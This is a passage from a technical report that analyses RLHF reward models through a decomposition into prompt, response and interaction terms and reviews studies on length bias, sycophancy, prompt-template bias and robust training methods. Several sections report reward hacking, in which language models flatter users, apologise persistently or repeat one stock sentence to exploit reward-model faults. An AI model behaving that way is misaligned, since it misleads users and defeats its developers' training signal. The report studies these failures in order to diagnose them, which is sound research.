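| 0.6B | 3.297 | 3.175 | 3.202 | 0.122 (0.067 to 0.180) | 0.095 (0.050 to 0.139) |
| 1.7B | 3.345 | 3.234 | 3.226 | 0.111 (0.062 to 0.157) | 0.118 (0.072 to 0.160) |

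The model with correct means did better at filtering in every matched pair of seeds, but the version without a mean term was the best at ordering responses to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3% at the larger size. A developer who chose between them by the usual within-prompt benchmark would therefore pick the worse model for filtering.

Training on HelpSteer2 pairs gave a similar result. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with correct means outperformed the one with shuffled means by 0.078 points (0.039 to 0.136), the one with no mean term by 0.060 (0.028 to 0.103) and the one trained with Bradley-Terry by 0.180 (0.124 to 0.244). This evidence is less clean because the model with correct means also ordered siblings better than the two control versions, so some of its advantage may not come from the prompt level.

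Nobody has yet shown that better selection of this kind produces a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data by raw and by centred scores, keeping 30% each time. The two selections shared only about 46% of their items. After preference training on either one, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 50% to 51% of judged comparisons against its starting point. When the two trained models were compared directly, two judges put the win rate at 51%, with intervals of 49% to 54% and 49% to 52%. This null result is weak evidence that the filter doesn't matter, because neither selection improved the model noticeably and the judges gave the same verdict in both presentation orders on at most 27% of prompts. The experiment also compared only raw and centred filtering, and did not compare models trained on correct means with the controls.

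### Prompt-template bias

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for removing prompt-level offsets for a different reason. Suppose the training data contain technical articles only under prompts that request them, and advertisements only under prompts that request those. Then no comparison determines how high the rewards for one format should be relative to the other. The reward model may give technical articles a high offset, and during reinforcement learning the language model may be rewarded for writing one even when the user asked for an advertisement.

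Wang and colleagues call this prompt-template bias. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scores a technical article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15). The offset depends on the response's format, so it belongs to g or h rather than to a(x), and it can therefore change which response to a given prompt is chosen.

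Their remedy adds a second output C(x), which the network computes at the last token of the prompt. Training adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss,

(r(x, y_c) − C(x))² + (r(x, y_r) − C(x))²,

with a small weight, and reinforcement learning then uses r(x, y) − C(x). In the example, the advertisement now scores −4.19 and the technical article −5.76.

C(x) is the same for both responses, so subtracting it cannot have caused this reversal. The change must come from retraining with the penalty. For a given pair, the penalty is smallest when C(x) lies halfway between the two scores. Even there it equals half the squared reward gap, so the penalty also discourages large gaps. Wang and colleagues do not make this calculation. Subtracting C(x) also leaves the best attainable language model unchanged, although it can make reinforcement learning more stable.

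The method had mixed results with Llama-2-7b. It raised the score on DROP, a reading comprehension test, from 29.5 to 31.6, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 89.7% to 74.0%, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints reduce accuracy. A version that also corrects for response length scored higher on MT-Bench, at 3.67, but that gain can't be attributed to the prompt offset alone.

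### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

Prompt-level information can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 overall but 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's mean. Choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would give over random choice.

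The variance shares show how little the overall figure depends on choices within prompts. Between-prompt variance made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels. The within-prompt part of the correlation is therefore

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06,

and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompt means. (Landesberg reports the shares but not this calculation.) A judge that chose at random within every prompt could still reach an overall correlation of 0.41.

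Selection was poor partly because GPT-5's scores were coarse, with about two thirds of the pairs receiving identical scores. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly raised the recovered improvement from 21% to 61%. Landesberg also recalibrated the scores of five judges with an increasing function, which raised their overall correlations by about 23% on average but left selection essentially unchanged.

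### When to centre

Centring makes no difference to choices within one prompt, and a developer should judge the reward model by its within-prompt accuracy. Giving language models the same prompts is a better way to compare them than centring. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred the averages of models that had answered different prompts, agreement with a judge's ranking on the full set of prompts did not clearly improve.

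Whether to use raw or centred scores for filtering across prompts depends on what the developer wants to keep. Centring subtracts the mean score of each prompt's rated responses. On HelpSteer, it lowered the scores' rank correlation with the ratings from 0.39–0.54 to 0.31–0.40. When the researchers centred the ratings in the same way, centring the scores raised the correlation from 0.22–0.31 to 0.42–0.56. Raw scores are therefore the better default for finding the most helpful responses in the pool, and centred scores for finding responses that are unusually good for their prompt. The second aim makes sense if the developer wants to keep hard prompts in the dataset even though their best answers are mediocre.

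A developer can test this default on a small labelled sample by subtracting a fraction λ of the reference mean, trying values of λ from 0 to 1, and keeping the one that selects the best responses according to the labels. A fixed threshold needs the same check on each new dataset. For five of the six reward models, a raw-score threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2.

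## Reading the shares as evidence of misalignment

A high response share does not by itself show that a reward model is misaligned, meaning that it favours responses people would not choose on careful reflection. That inference assumes that any reward a response earns under every prompt is undeserved and that any reward it earns by fitting the prompt is deserved, and neither assumption holds in general.

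*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* builds both assumptions into a training method. It treats the context-free features of a response as artefacts and gives extra credit to responses from which a decoder can reconstruct the prompt. On safety data, this can favour a dangerous answer that addresses the question directly over a refusal, which looks "off-topic" beside it. The researchers therefore don't apply the extra credit when the prompt is much harder to reconstruct from the preferred response than from the rejected one. Their decoder also did no better than chance at distinguishing chosen responses from rejected ones. They take this to mean that the decoder supplies information the labels lack. It equally suggests that people chose between these responses for reasons other than how much of the prompt each one reflected.

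### Four preferences

**Length.** A reward model that rewards or penalizes length under every prompt has a length component in g. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution, a short correct one (171 words on average) and a padded correct one (477 words). If length made no difference, a model would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one was short or padded. An older model preferred the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes chose a wrong solution over a long correct one. A bonus for length and a penalty of the same size add the same amount to Var g, so S cannot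 distinguish them.

Clear grammar and the absence of dangerous instructions deserve credit under almost any prompt, so the prompt-independent component, g, can reflect general quality rather than misalignment. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared reward models' choices with the majority of three human judges on 100 pairs per feature. The models they tested preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half. A stronger preference is therefore not necessarily more mistaken. However, each pair came with a single prompt, and the advantage of lists might disappear if the prompt asked for a poem. Until someone scores the same pairs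 under several prompts, it is unclear how much of that advantage belongs in g.

**Sycophancy.** Let two users ask for the capital of Australia. One adds that it is probably Canberra and the other that it is probably Sydney. A reward model gives 1 point for the correct answer and 3 points for agreeing with the user:

| | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests Canberra | 4 | 0 |
| User suggests Sydney | 1 | 3 |

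Canberra leads by 4 and then trails by 2, so its average lead is 1 and S is 0.1. If the reward were for correctness alone, Canberra would lead by 1 both times and S would be 1. The misaligned reward model has the lower S in this example, so a developer who trained for a low S would encourage flattery.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make the same point about the underlying bias, which can favour opposite answers for users on opposite sides of an issue. They took many prompts containing a user's mistake and, for each one, generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

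Fein and colleagues started from questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The candidate answers stayed the same, so in each of these cases the change in prompt reversed the ranking. Some of these reversals may not be flattery. When the user suggested the correct answer, the older model with the 63% rate favoured it in only 60% of cases, although it had always ranked that answer first without a suggestion. Adding any text seems to disturb its ranking.

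Some flattery belongs in the response term instead, because a reward model could give a bonus for praising the question under every prompt. For example, one of the rewritten answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which doesn't require the user to have stated an opinion.

**A preference under one kind of prompt.** OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without either word. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

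The share that such a preference produces is easy to derive. If a feature adds d points under a fraction q of prompts and nothing under the rest, its average lead is qd and the variance of the lead is q(1 − q)d². Then

S = q²d² / (q²d² + q(1 − q)d²) = q.

At q = 2.5%, S is 0.025 however large d is. OpenAI does not report S, so this figure is only illustrative. As with sycophancy, this fault looks like close attention to the prompt.

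### Decomposing the error

All four cases depend on how the scores compare with the ones the responses deserve. Let r* be a trusted reward on the same scale as r, and define the error as

e(x, y) = r(x, y) − r*(x, y).

The error has a four-term decomposition of its own. Averages of differences are differences of averages, so under a single reference distribution

g_e = g − g* and h_e = h − h*,

where g* and h* are the response and interaction terms of r*. The error's mean and prompt term cancel from reward gaps. For two independently drawn responses, the gap is wrong by an amount with variance 2(Var g_e + Var h_e). The response part is

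Var g_e = Var g + Var g* − 2 Cov(g, g*),

and the interaction part has the same form. S uses only Var g and Var h. It leaves out how far the learned terms agree with the trusted ones, and the size of the error depends on exactly that.

Two reward models with equal S show how much this can matter. Each scores a clear answer and a padded answer, once under an ordinary question and once under a question that asks for brevity. According to the trusted reward, the clear answer should lead by 1 point on the ordinary question and by 3 when the user wants brevity. One model gives these scores:

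| | Clear answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 5 | 4 |
| Question asking for brevity | 2 | −1 |

The other gives these:

| | Clear answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0 | 3 |
| Question asking for brevity | 1 | 2 |

In both tables Var g is 1, Var h is 0.25 and S is 0.8, the same as for the trusted reward. The model that scores the clear answer higher has the right gaps, so g_e and h_e are zero. The model that scores the padded answer higher has gaps of −3 and −1, each 4 points too low. The error is the same under both questions, so it is all in g_e. The request for brevity correctly raises the clear answer's relative score by 2 points, so this model's interaction term is right even though it ranks the wrong answer first under both questions.

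An interaction error can be harmless by comparison. If a third model gave the clear answer leads of 3 and 1 instead of 1 and 3, S would again be 0.8 and all of the error would be in h_e, but the model would choose correctly under both questions. An analyst should therefore report how often the error changes the choice, along with the two variances.

The two rewards must also be on a common scale. If r is 2r*, the error is as large as r*, although the two rewards rank responses identically. One remedy is to multiply r by the constant that brings its within-prompt scores closest to those of r*. The remaining error is a fraction 1 − ρ² of the within-prompt variance of r*, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores after subtracting each prompt's mean. This rescaling does not affect best-of-N sampling. In training with a penalty for departing from the reference model, doubling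 every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can compensate by doubling β.

### Substitutes for the trusted reward

Since r* is not available, the most direct substitute is a set of human judgements of the same responses under several prompts, which also supplies g* and h*. These judgements are noisy, and the noise biases the estimate of Var h_e but not that of Var g_e. If each rating in the crossed table contains independent noise with variance v, the noise adds v to the mean squares of both the responses and the interaction. The estimate of Var g_e subtracts one mean square from the other, so the noise cancels on average. The estimate of Var h_e is too high by v, so noise from careless rating can be mistaken for the reward model misreading prompts.

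The bias can be large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the reliability of a single rater's helpfulness scores on HelpSteer2 at 0.62. If the other 38% of the variance is noise, noise still makes up 17% of the variance in the average of three raters. The analyst can remove the bias by splitting the raters into two groups, computing h_e separately against each group's ratings, and averaging the product of the two errors instead of the square of one, because independent noise then averages to zero.

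Some datasets already contain the necessary reversals. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) provides more than 20,000 paired examples in which one added context favours one completion and another context favours the other. If the two preferences are equally strong, both completions should have the same average score across the two contexts, so any difference between a reward model's averages is response-term error. The examples give only the direction of each preference, so equal strength remains an assumption. GPT-4 Turbo generated the examples to be ones that people would agree on, which made them clear but also rather easy.

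On tasks with checkable answers, an analyst can test a reward model without relying on human judgement. If the answer to one sum is 12 and the answer to another is 15, the model can score both numbers under both sums. Each number is right for one sum and wrong for the other, so the trusted reward is pure interaction, and a reward model that gives "12" a higher average has an error in its response term. Correctness doesn't determine how many points a right answer deserves, so the analyst has to fit the scale or count how often the model scores the wrong number higher.

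Fein and colleagues studied hedging on tasks with checkable answers. When the correct answer opened by admitting uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. A good reward would penalize hedging when the answer is right and favor it when the answer is wrong, and whether an answer is right depends on the question. A uniform penalty for hedging therefore puts a preference into g that partly belongs in h.

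Where no substitute covers the whole table, known features can explain parts of it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and an analyst can regress g(y) on such counts. Regressing h on them would explain nothing, because h averages to zero over prompts for each response and is therefore uncorrelated with anything computed from the response alone. To explain h, the analyst needs a feature that depends on both the prompt and the response, such as length multiplied by whether the user asked for brevity, or whether the response agrees with the user.

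A reward model's coefficient is evidence of error only if it differs from the one estimated from human judgements. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the five features they studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices on the same rewritten pairs. Rewriting responses also helps separate features that occur together, which is difficult with regression. Long answers, for example, are often more complete. To keep traces of the rewriting out of the comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each response twice, first adding the feature and then removing it, and compared the two rewritten versions.

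### What optimisation does to each term

Substituting r = r* + e into Zhao's formula for the best attainable language model gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) · exp(g_e(y)/β) · exp(h_e(x, y)/β).

The first two factors describe the language model that the trusted reward would produce. The others describe how the error changes that model, and the error's prompt term does not appear in them. A response-term error of 2 points multiplies an answer's odds by 7.4 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.5. Unlike an interaction error, it has this effect under every prompt.

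This leads to an observable sign. Imagine a reference model that gives the simple answer to 80% of children and 20% of botanists, and a reward model that always scores the simple answer 2 points higher. The best attainable language model then behaves as follows:

| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answer to the child | 80% | 97% | 99.5% |
| Simple answer to the botanist | 20% | 65% | 93% |
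| Mutual information between request and answer | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Answers to different requests become more alike, and the fall in mutual information (in natural-log units, for equally common requests) measures by how much. The reversing reward from the start of the report favours the simple answer by 2 points for the child and the technical one by 2 for the botanist. With that reward at β = 1, the botanist would get the simple answer only 3% of the time, and the mutual information would rise to 0.55. When a response-term error dominates, outputs should therefore drift towards the same features whatever the user asks.

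The same drift in log-odds can change percentages by different amounts. At β = 1, the simple answer's log-odds rise by exactly 2 with both the child and the botanist, but its share rises by 17 points with the child and 45 with the botanist. Shapira and colleagues give the corresponding rule for a feature that many responses share, such as flattery. Under weak optimisation, the feature's frequency p rises by about p(1 − p) times its average reward advantage, divided by β. (They define β as the inverse of the β used here.) An advantage of 0.2β adds 5 percentage points if half of the reference responses flatter the user, but only 0.2 if 1% do. In their experiments, as N increased in best-of-N sampling, agreement with users' mistakes became more common on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and rarer on the others, which matches the predicted direction.

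Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, provide evidence that responses become less relevant to the prompt during reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the reward model's faults. Responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking showed an unusually large "energy loss", the amount by which the summed absolute activations fall from the input to the output of the language model's final layer. In three language models, responses with a large increase in energy loss also depended less on their context. The team measured this by comparing how predictable each response was with and without that context.

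This matches the sign derived above, but it doesn't show that the response term is the cause, since Miao and colleagues did not decompose the reward. Their theorem gives less support than the measurements. It gives an upper bound on the mutual information between prompt and response that falls as energy loss increases up to a threshold, then rises. Even below the threshold, a falling upper bound doesn't force the mutual information to fall.

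More extreme cases are easier to interpret. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a language model trained on mathematics with a reward model that penalised wrong steps ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so it avoided the penalty whatever the problem was. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the language model apologised persistently until training collapsed. *SuperHF* (2023) shows the effect of β, since models trained without a penalty for departing from the reference model reached the highest rewards and produced nearly the same completions.

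Uniform outputs can also have causes other than the reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed one family of models through successive training stages. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model, had already removed 62% of the base model's diversity in one line of models and 38% in another. The measure compares several answers to the same prompt, and these may converge because the prompt has one best answer. A well-aligned interaction term would produce that kind of convergence. Convergence across prompts is the sign of a response-term error. Even reinforcement learning does not always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which reinforcement learning reduced diversity both within and across prompts for summarisation, but made no meaningful difference in another setting.

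The goblin case shows that an error confined to h can also produce the uniform drift that would normally point to g. As mentions of goblins rose during training under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, although no reward had favoured them there. The formula for the best attainable language model treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit learned under one can spread to others. OpenAI adds that outputs containing the habit later entered the supervised fine-tuning data, which reinforced it. Scoring pairs of responses with and without the feature under many prompts distinguishes the two explanations. If the error is in h, the reward model's preference stays confined to certain prompts even when the language model's habit has spread.

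### What the diagnosis misses

Rare triggers are easy to miss in averages. A table of 20 randomly chosen prompts has a 60% chance of containing none from a category that makes up 2.5% of the total. Even when such prompts appear in the right proportion, they have little weight. An error that adds 4 points to a gap under one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.016 to the mean squared gap, although it may determine every choice under that prompt. The analyst should therefore sample deliberately from each kind of prompt that matters and report the largest errors beside the averages, though this still won't reveal a trigger nobody thought to include.

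Errors that the reward model shares with its raters are invisible for a different reason. The default biases that Xing describes can add a bonus b(y) to the fitted scores, for example for familiar formats. If the same raters supply r*, the bonus appears in both rewards and cancels from e. Xing also distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. When one of two answers is subtly misleading, raters may split evenly, and the substitute for r* then has a gap of zero where the true gap is large. More raters of the same kind do not help, but experts with time to check the claims might. Raters who did not write the prompts might also help, because Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own questions reward agreement with their own misconceptions.

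A crossed table also gives little information about responses unlike those it contains. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that responses exploiting a reward model are outliers relative to those the language model produced before reinforcement learning. A table filled with those earlier responses would contain few that exploit the reward model.

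Such responses matter more under some optimisation methods than others. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and an undeserved lead of 10 points over all the others, whose rewards are equal. At β = 0.5, the formula for the best attainable model makes that response about 485 times as likely as all the others combined. Best-of-16 sampling would almost never encounter it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model with a single prompt that errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect gradient training. But the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is weakest for long runs. A practical precaution is to add responses from the partly trained language model to the table and decompose the error again.

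Shang and colleagues raise a further problem, which applies even to a complete table, that some errors do no harm. A response that already scores below the language model's average generally loses probability, so scoring it too low changes little. Undervaluing a mediocre but common response can even speed up learning, because it keeps the language model from settling on it. Var g_e and Var h_e count these errors in full. When Shang and colleagues weighted ranking errors by their likely harm, their accuracy measures typically predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

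### From a pattern to the next test

Since every pattern in the shares or the outputs has several possible causes, the useful next step is the test that separates them.

| Observed pattern | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High S on related prompts | People also prefer the same responses throughout; the reward model misses the differences between requests | Have people judge the same pairs under the same prompts, then estimate g_e and h_e |
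| Low S on related prompts | The scores follow the requests; they follow the user's opinions; they react to wording | Score paraphrases, then regress h on agreement with the user |
| g rises or falls with length | Length accompanies quality; the reward model has a length bias | Vary length while holding correctness fixed |
| The preferred answer changes with the user's stated view | Sycophancy; disturbance by any added text | Add a correct suggestion, then an irrelevant remark |
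| One feature spreads across outputs to all prompts | Response-term error; a habit learned under one kind of prompt; supervised fine-tuning | Score pairs with and without the feature under many prompts, and check the model from before reinforcement learning |
| Answers to one prompt converge, but answers to different prompts stay distinct | Each prompt has a best answer; an interaction error favours a wrong one | Check the common answer to each prompt against r* |
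| Reward rises and human ratings fall, although the table shows little error | Responses outside the table; rare prompts | Add responses from the trained model and sample each kind of prompt separately |
| Reward and ordinary ratings both rise, but expert ratings fall | Errors shared with the raters | Use expert judgements as r* and decompose the error again |

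## Training reward models to use the prompt

When each response occurs with only one prompt, a function that ignores the prompt can fit pairwise data as well as any other, so adding more comparisons of this kind does not require a reward model to use the prompt. Researchers have tried changing which pairs the model trains on, adding new pairs, adding terms to the loss, and replacing pairwise choices with ratings. Only some of these changes rule out the prompt-blind function r0, which gives every response the score it has under its original prompt.

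| Change to training | Can r0 still fit as well as r? |
|---|---|
| Train more on some of the original pairs | Yes |
| Add responses borrowed from other prompts | No, because a borrowed response wins under one prompt and loses under another |
| Add the same pair under a prompt that reverses the preference | No |
| Add a signal or penalty computed from the original pairs | Yes |
| Replace choices with ratings of the original responses | Yes |

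The "yes" entries follow from the definition of r0, which agrees with r on every original prompt-response pair. A method with a "yes" may still work, but its effect on scores under other prompts depends on how the network generalises, because the labels do not determine those scores.

### Selecting pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues compute a prompt-free gap t for each pair of responses and train on the pairs where t is small. The gap t is the balanced summary of the pair's reward gaps over many prompts. Each reward gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, so a negative t means that the model tends to score the rejected response higher.

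1. Draw a pair from the dataset and compute t under the current reward model.
2. If t is below a threshold λ, add the pair to the batch. Otherwise return it to the dataset, up to a fixed number of times.
3. When the batch is full, update the reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Divide all the values of t from this step, including those of the returned pairs, into a low and a high cluster, and find the boundary between them.
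5. Set the new λ to α times the old one plus 1 − α times the boundary, with α = 0.9 or 0.8.

The threshold starts at 0, so the first batch contains only pairs on which the model favours the rejected response. Suppose five pairs have t values of −1, 0, 1, 4 and 6. They form clusters with means of 0 and 5, so the boundary is 2.5, and with α = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.25. If the boundary stays at 2.5, the threshold reaches 1.63 after ten steps. Because the threshold moves gradually, one unusual batch doesn't change the selection abruptly.

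The reasoning is that a Bradley-Terry update raises the total gap without controlling which part of it grows. If t is already large, the update may strengthen a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt. If t is negative, growth in either part helps.

Mao and colleagues tested this on a deliberately biased subset of the SHP dataset, in which the longer response won 80% of the pairs. Ordinary training of a 1-billion-parameter model quickly produced large prompt-free gaps favouring long responses. Selection raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%, with standard deviations of about 1 point over three seeds. Both models were weak, since guessing would score 50%.

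The gains were similar with larger models and ordinary data. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy, with a rival method called RRM for comparison.

| Base model and training data | Standard training | RRM | Selection by t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 300,000 mixed pairs | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B, 300,000 mixed pairs | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
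| Mistral-7B, SHP | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

In best-of-32 sampling, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval-2, a test of chat responses, rose from 35.8% to 44.7%, compared with 41.1% for RRM. After DPO training on responses ranked by each reward model, the win rate was 40.6%, compared with 39.5% for RRM, a difference within the variation between seeds.

These results are from 2025, and none of the models in the table is as accurate as the best released reward models of similar size. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured accuracies of at least 0.84 on every section of RewardBench for both 8-billion-parameter Skywork models. It is unclear whether selection would help with training data that already produce a model this accurate.

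It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from using other prompts. If a reward model ignores the prompt, t equals the ordinary reward gap for every pair, and the algorithm selects pairs that the model has not yet learned. The same happens when the original prompt gets all the weight (p = 1). Mao and colleagues do not give the value of p for these experiments. They discuss selecting by the ordinary gap but do not include it as a control, which would take little compute because it needs only two scores per pair.

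### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues introduced RRM (robust reward model) in 2024. In its causal graph, a response affects its reward through a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and response together, and through a context-free artefact, such as length, which depends on the response alone. RRM tries to block the route through the artefact.

The artefact contributes only to g, but the contextual signal can also contribute to g, as it did with the rule that gave 1 point for a simple answer to a child. Completely removing the artefact's influence would therefore not necessarily bring S to zero.

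RRM adds training pairs that include responses written for other prompts. It labels a response to the current prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and labels two responses written for other prompts as a tie. Every response then wins under its own prompt and loses under others, so its length or format no longer predicts whether it wins.

These labels mostly teach topical relevance, which most existing reward models already recognise well. In the example of the plant and loan questions, answer A leads its sibling B by 2 points under their own question. Ordinary comparisons left the gap between the loan answers under the plant question undetermined. A tie sets that gap to 0, which makes S equal to 0.5 for each pair of siblings. With K unrelated questions, the gap is 2 under one question and 0 under the rest, so S is 1/K, or 0.01 for a hundred questions. But the labels include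 no comparison of a simple and a technical plant answer for two different readers, so the model could still prefer the same answer for the child and the botanist.

Ties can also remove valid quality signals. A polite and an abusive answer about loans are both useless for the plant question, but most people would still prefer the polite one. Training on a tie teaches the model not to reward politeness in off-topic answers, which lowers its average reward for politeness. Mao and colleagues raise a related objection, that training on artificial mismatches interferes with meaningful preferences. Their method scores mismatched pairs but never trains on them.

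The evidence on safety is contradictory. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3-8B, RRM raised safety accuracy from 0.67 to 0.75. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, it lowered safety accuracy from 89.7% to 81.0% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 83.2% to 68.9% for a 2-billion-parameter one, while raising reasoning accuracy by 8.5 and 13.3 points. The Gemma experiments adapted RRM to a Bradley-Terry model, which has no ties, by penalising the squared gap between tied responses. Stock refusals may also contribute to the drop, because a refusal borrowed from another prompt can be a good reply to a dangerous request, but RRM labels it as the loser. Neither paper tests this explanation.

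### Reversing the preference

Labelling the same two responses under prompts that call for opposite choices supplies the missing information directly, because it determines the interaction contrast. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* contains paired examples of this kind, in which each completion is preferred under one of the two contexts.

A dataset made up entirely of reversals has its own bias. Each response wins once and loses once, so if the preferences are equally strong, the best-fitting average gap is zero for every pair. A reward model could learn from this that general quality does not matter. Suppose instead that a fraction ρ of the pairs reverse between two equally common prompts, that the rest keep the same winner, and that every gap has a size of 2. The pairs that keep their winner contribute only to Var g and the others only to Var h, so

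S = 1 − ρ.

The developer's choice of pairs therefore determines the S that the model learns from the labels. The pairs should reflect how often people's preferences reverse, so they should include some where every reader prefers a clear answer to a muddled one. Paraphrases with unchanged labels would also help, since without them the model could learn to reverse its ranking whenever the wording changes.

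Mao and colleagues' adversarial-prompt test shows that adding reversed pairs can lower a reward model's accuracy. They took half of SHP and added a copy of each pair with the labels switched and a matching request for a long or short response appended. A model trained only on the original data averaged 52.0% on RewardBench. Adding the reversed copies lowered the average to 46.4%, and selecting pairs by t raised it to 51.6%.

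The added pairs were easy because each could be settled by comparing the lengths of the two responses. According to Mao and colleagues, the model overfitted to these pairs and came to prefer the responses that people had originally rejected. Selection helped by favouring the original pairs, which were harder to learn. The test shows that selection can protect a model from unhelpful additions, but it does not show a benefit from reversals, since 51.6% is no better than training without them. Two fixed sentences about length are also a poor sample of the ways a prompt can change which answer is better. Requests that vary audience, purpose and format would be harder to satisfy with one shortcut.

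### Rewarding responses that reveal the prompt

CARP, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, changes the loss but not the training pairs. In its causal graph, an intention in the prompt and an independent artefact together produce the response. A decoder should be able to recover the prompt from a response that fulfils the intention.

The training data for the decoder are 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them written by different language models. Responses to the same prompt share its intention but vary in style, so stylistic features should average out. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a language model's internal state by a small number of active features, encodes each response. A linear decoder D then predicts the prompt's embedding v(x). The semantic alignment score is the squared error,

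s(x, y) = ‖D(y) − v(x)‖²,

so a lower score means better alignment. The decoder gave the original response a better score than a padded or flattering rewrite in 87.7% of 300 cases. With one response per prompt the figure was 79.3%, and quadrupling the number of prompts raised it only to 83.3%.

The reward model then trains with the loss

−log σ(r_c − r_r + k(s_c − s_r)),

where c marks the chosen response, r the rejected one, and k sets the strength of the signal. If the chosen response has the lower s, the extra term is negative and the model must widen the reward gap to compensate. On the training pairs, the best-fitting reward is the ordinary one minus k·s.

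Applying the four-term decomposition to −k·s shows that this bonus affects both parts of the reward. (The derivation is not in the paper.) Let v̄ be the average prompt embedding and D̄ the average decoded one. Expanding the square gives the interaction term

2k (D(y) − D̄) · (v(x) − v̄),

which rewards a match between prompt and response, as intended. Averaging over prompts gives the response term, which is −k‖D(y) − v̄‖² plus a constant. A response from which the decoder recovers something close to the average prompt therefore earns a bonus under every prompt.

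Let v be one-dimensional, with value −1 for the child's request and +1 for the botanist's. The decoder recovers −1 from a simple answer, +1 from a technical answer and 0 from a vague one. Over the two requests, the squared error averages 2 for the simple and technical answers and 1 for the vague one. With k = 1, the vague answer's response term is therefore 1 point higher than the others', although under each request the suitable answer still scores 1 point higher than the vague one. S is 0.08 for this bonus, so the bonus is mostly interaction, but it also slightly favors vague answers.

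The signal is surprisingly strong. The 9-billion-parameter model used k = 64,000, so a difference of 0.001 in s changes the required reward gap by 64 points. If the chosen response is better aligned by that amount, training keeps widening the gap until it reaches about 64. If it is worse aligned by that amount, the loss is almost zero and the pair has almost no influence on training. Differences of 0.001 cannot have been rare, because the method switches the signal off when the chosen response is worse by more than 0.005, and this affected about 7% of the data. If the published values are on the same scale, CARP is largely another form of data selection.

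| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Standard | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, all pairs | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
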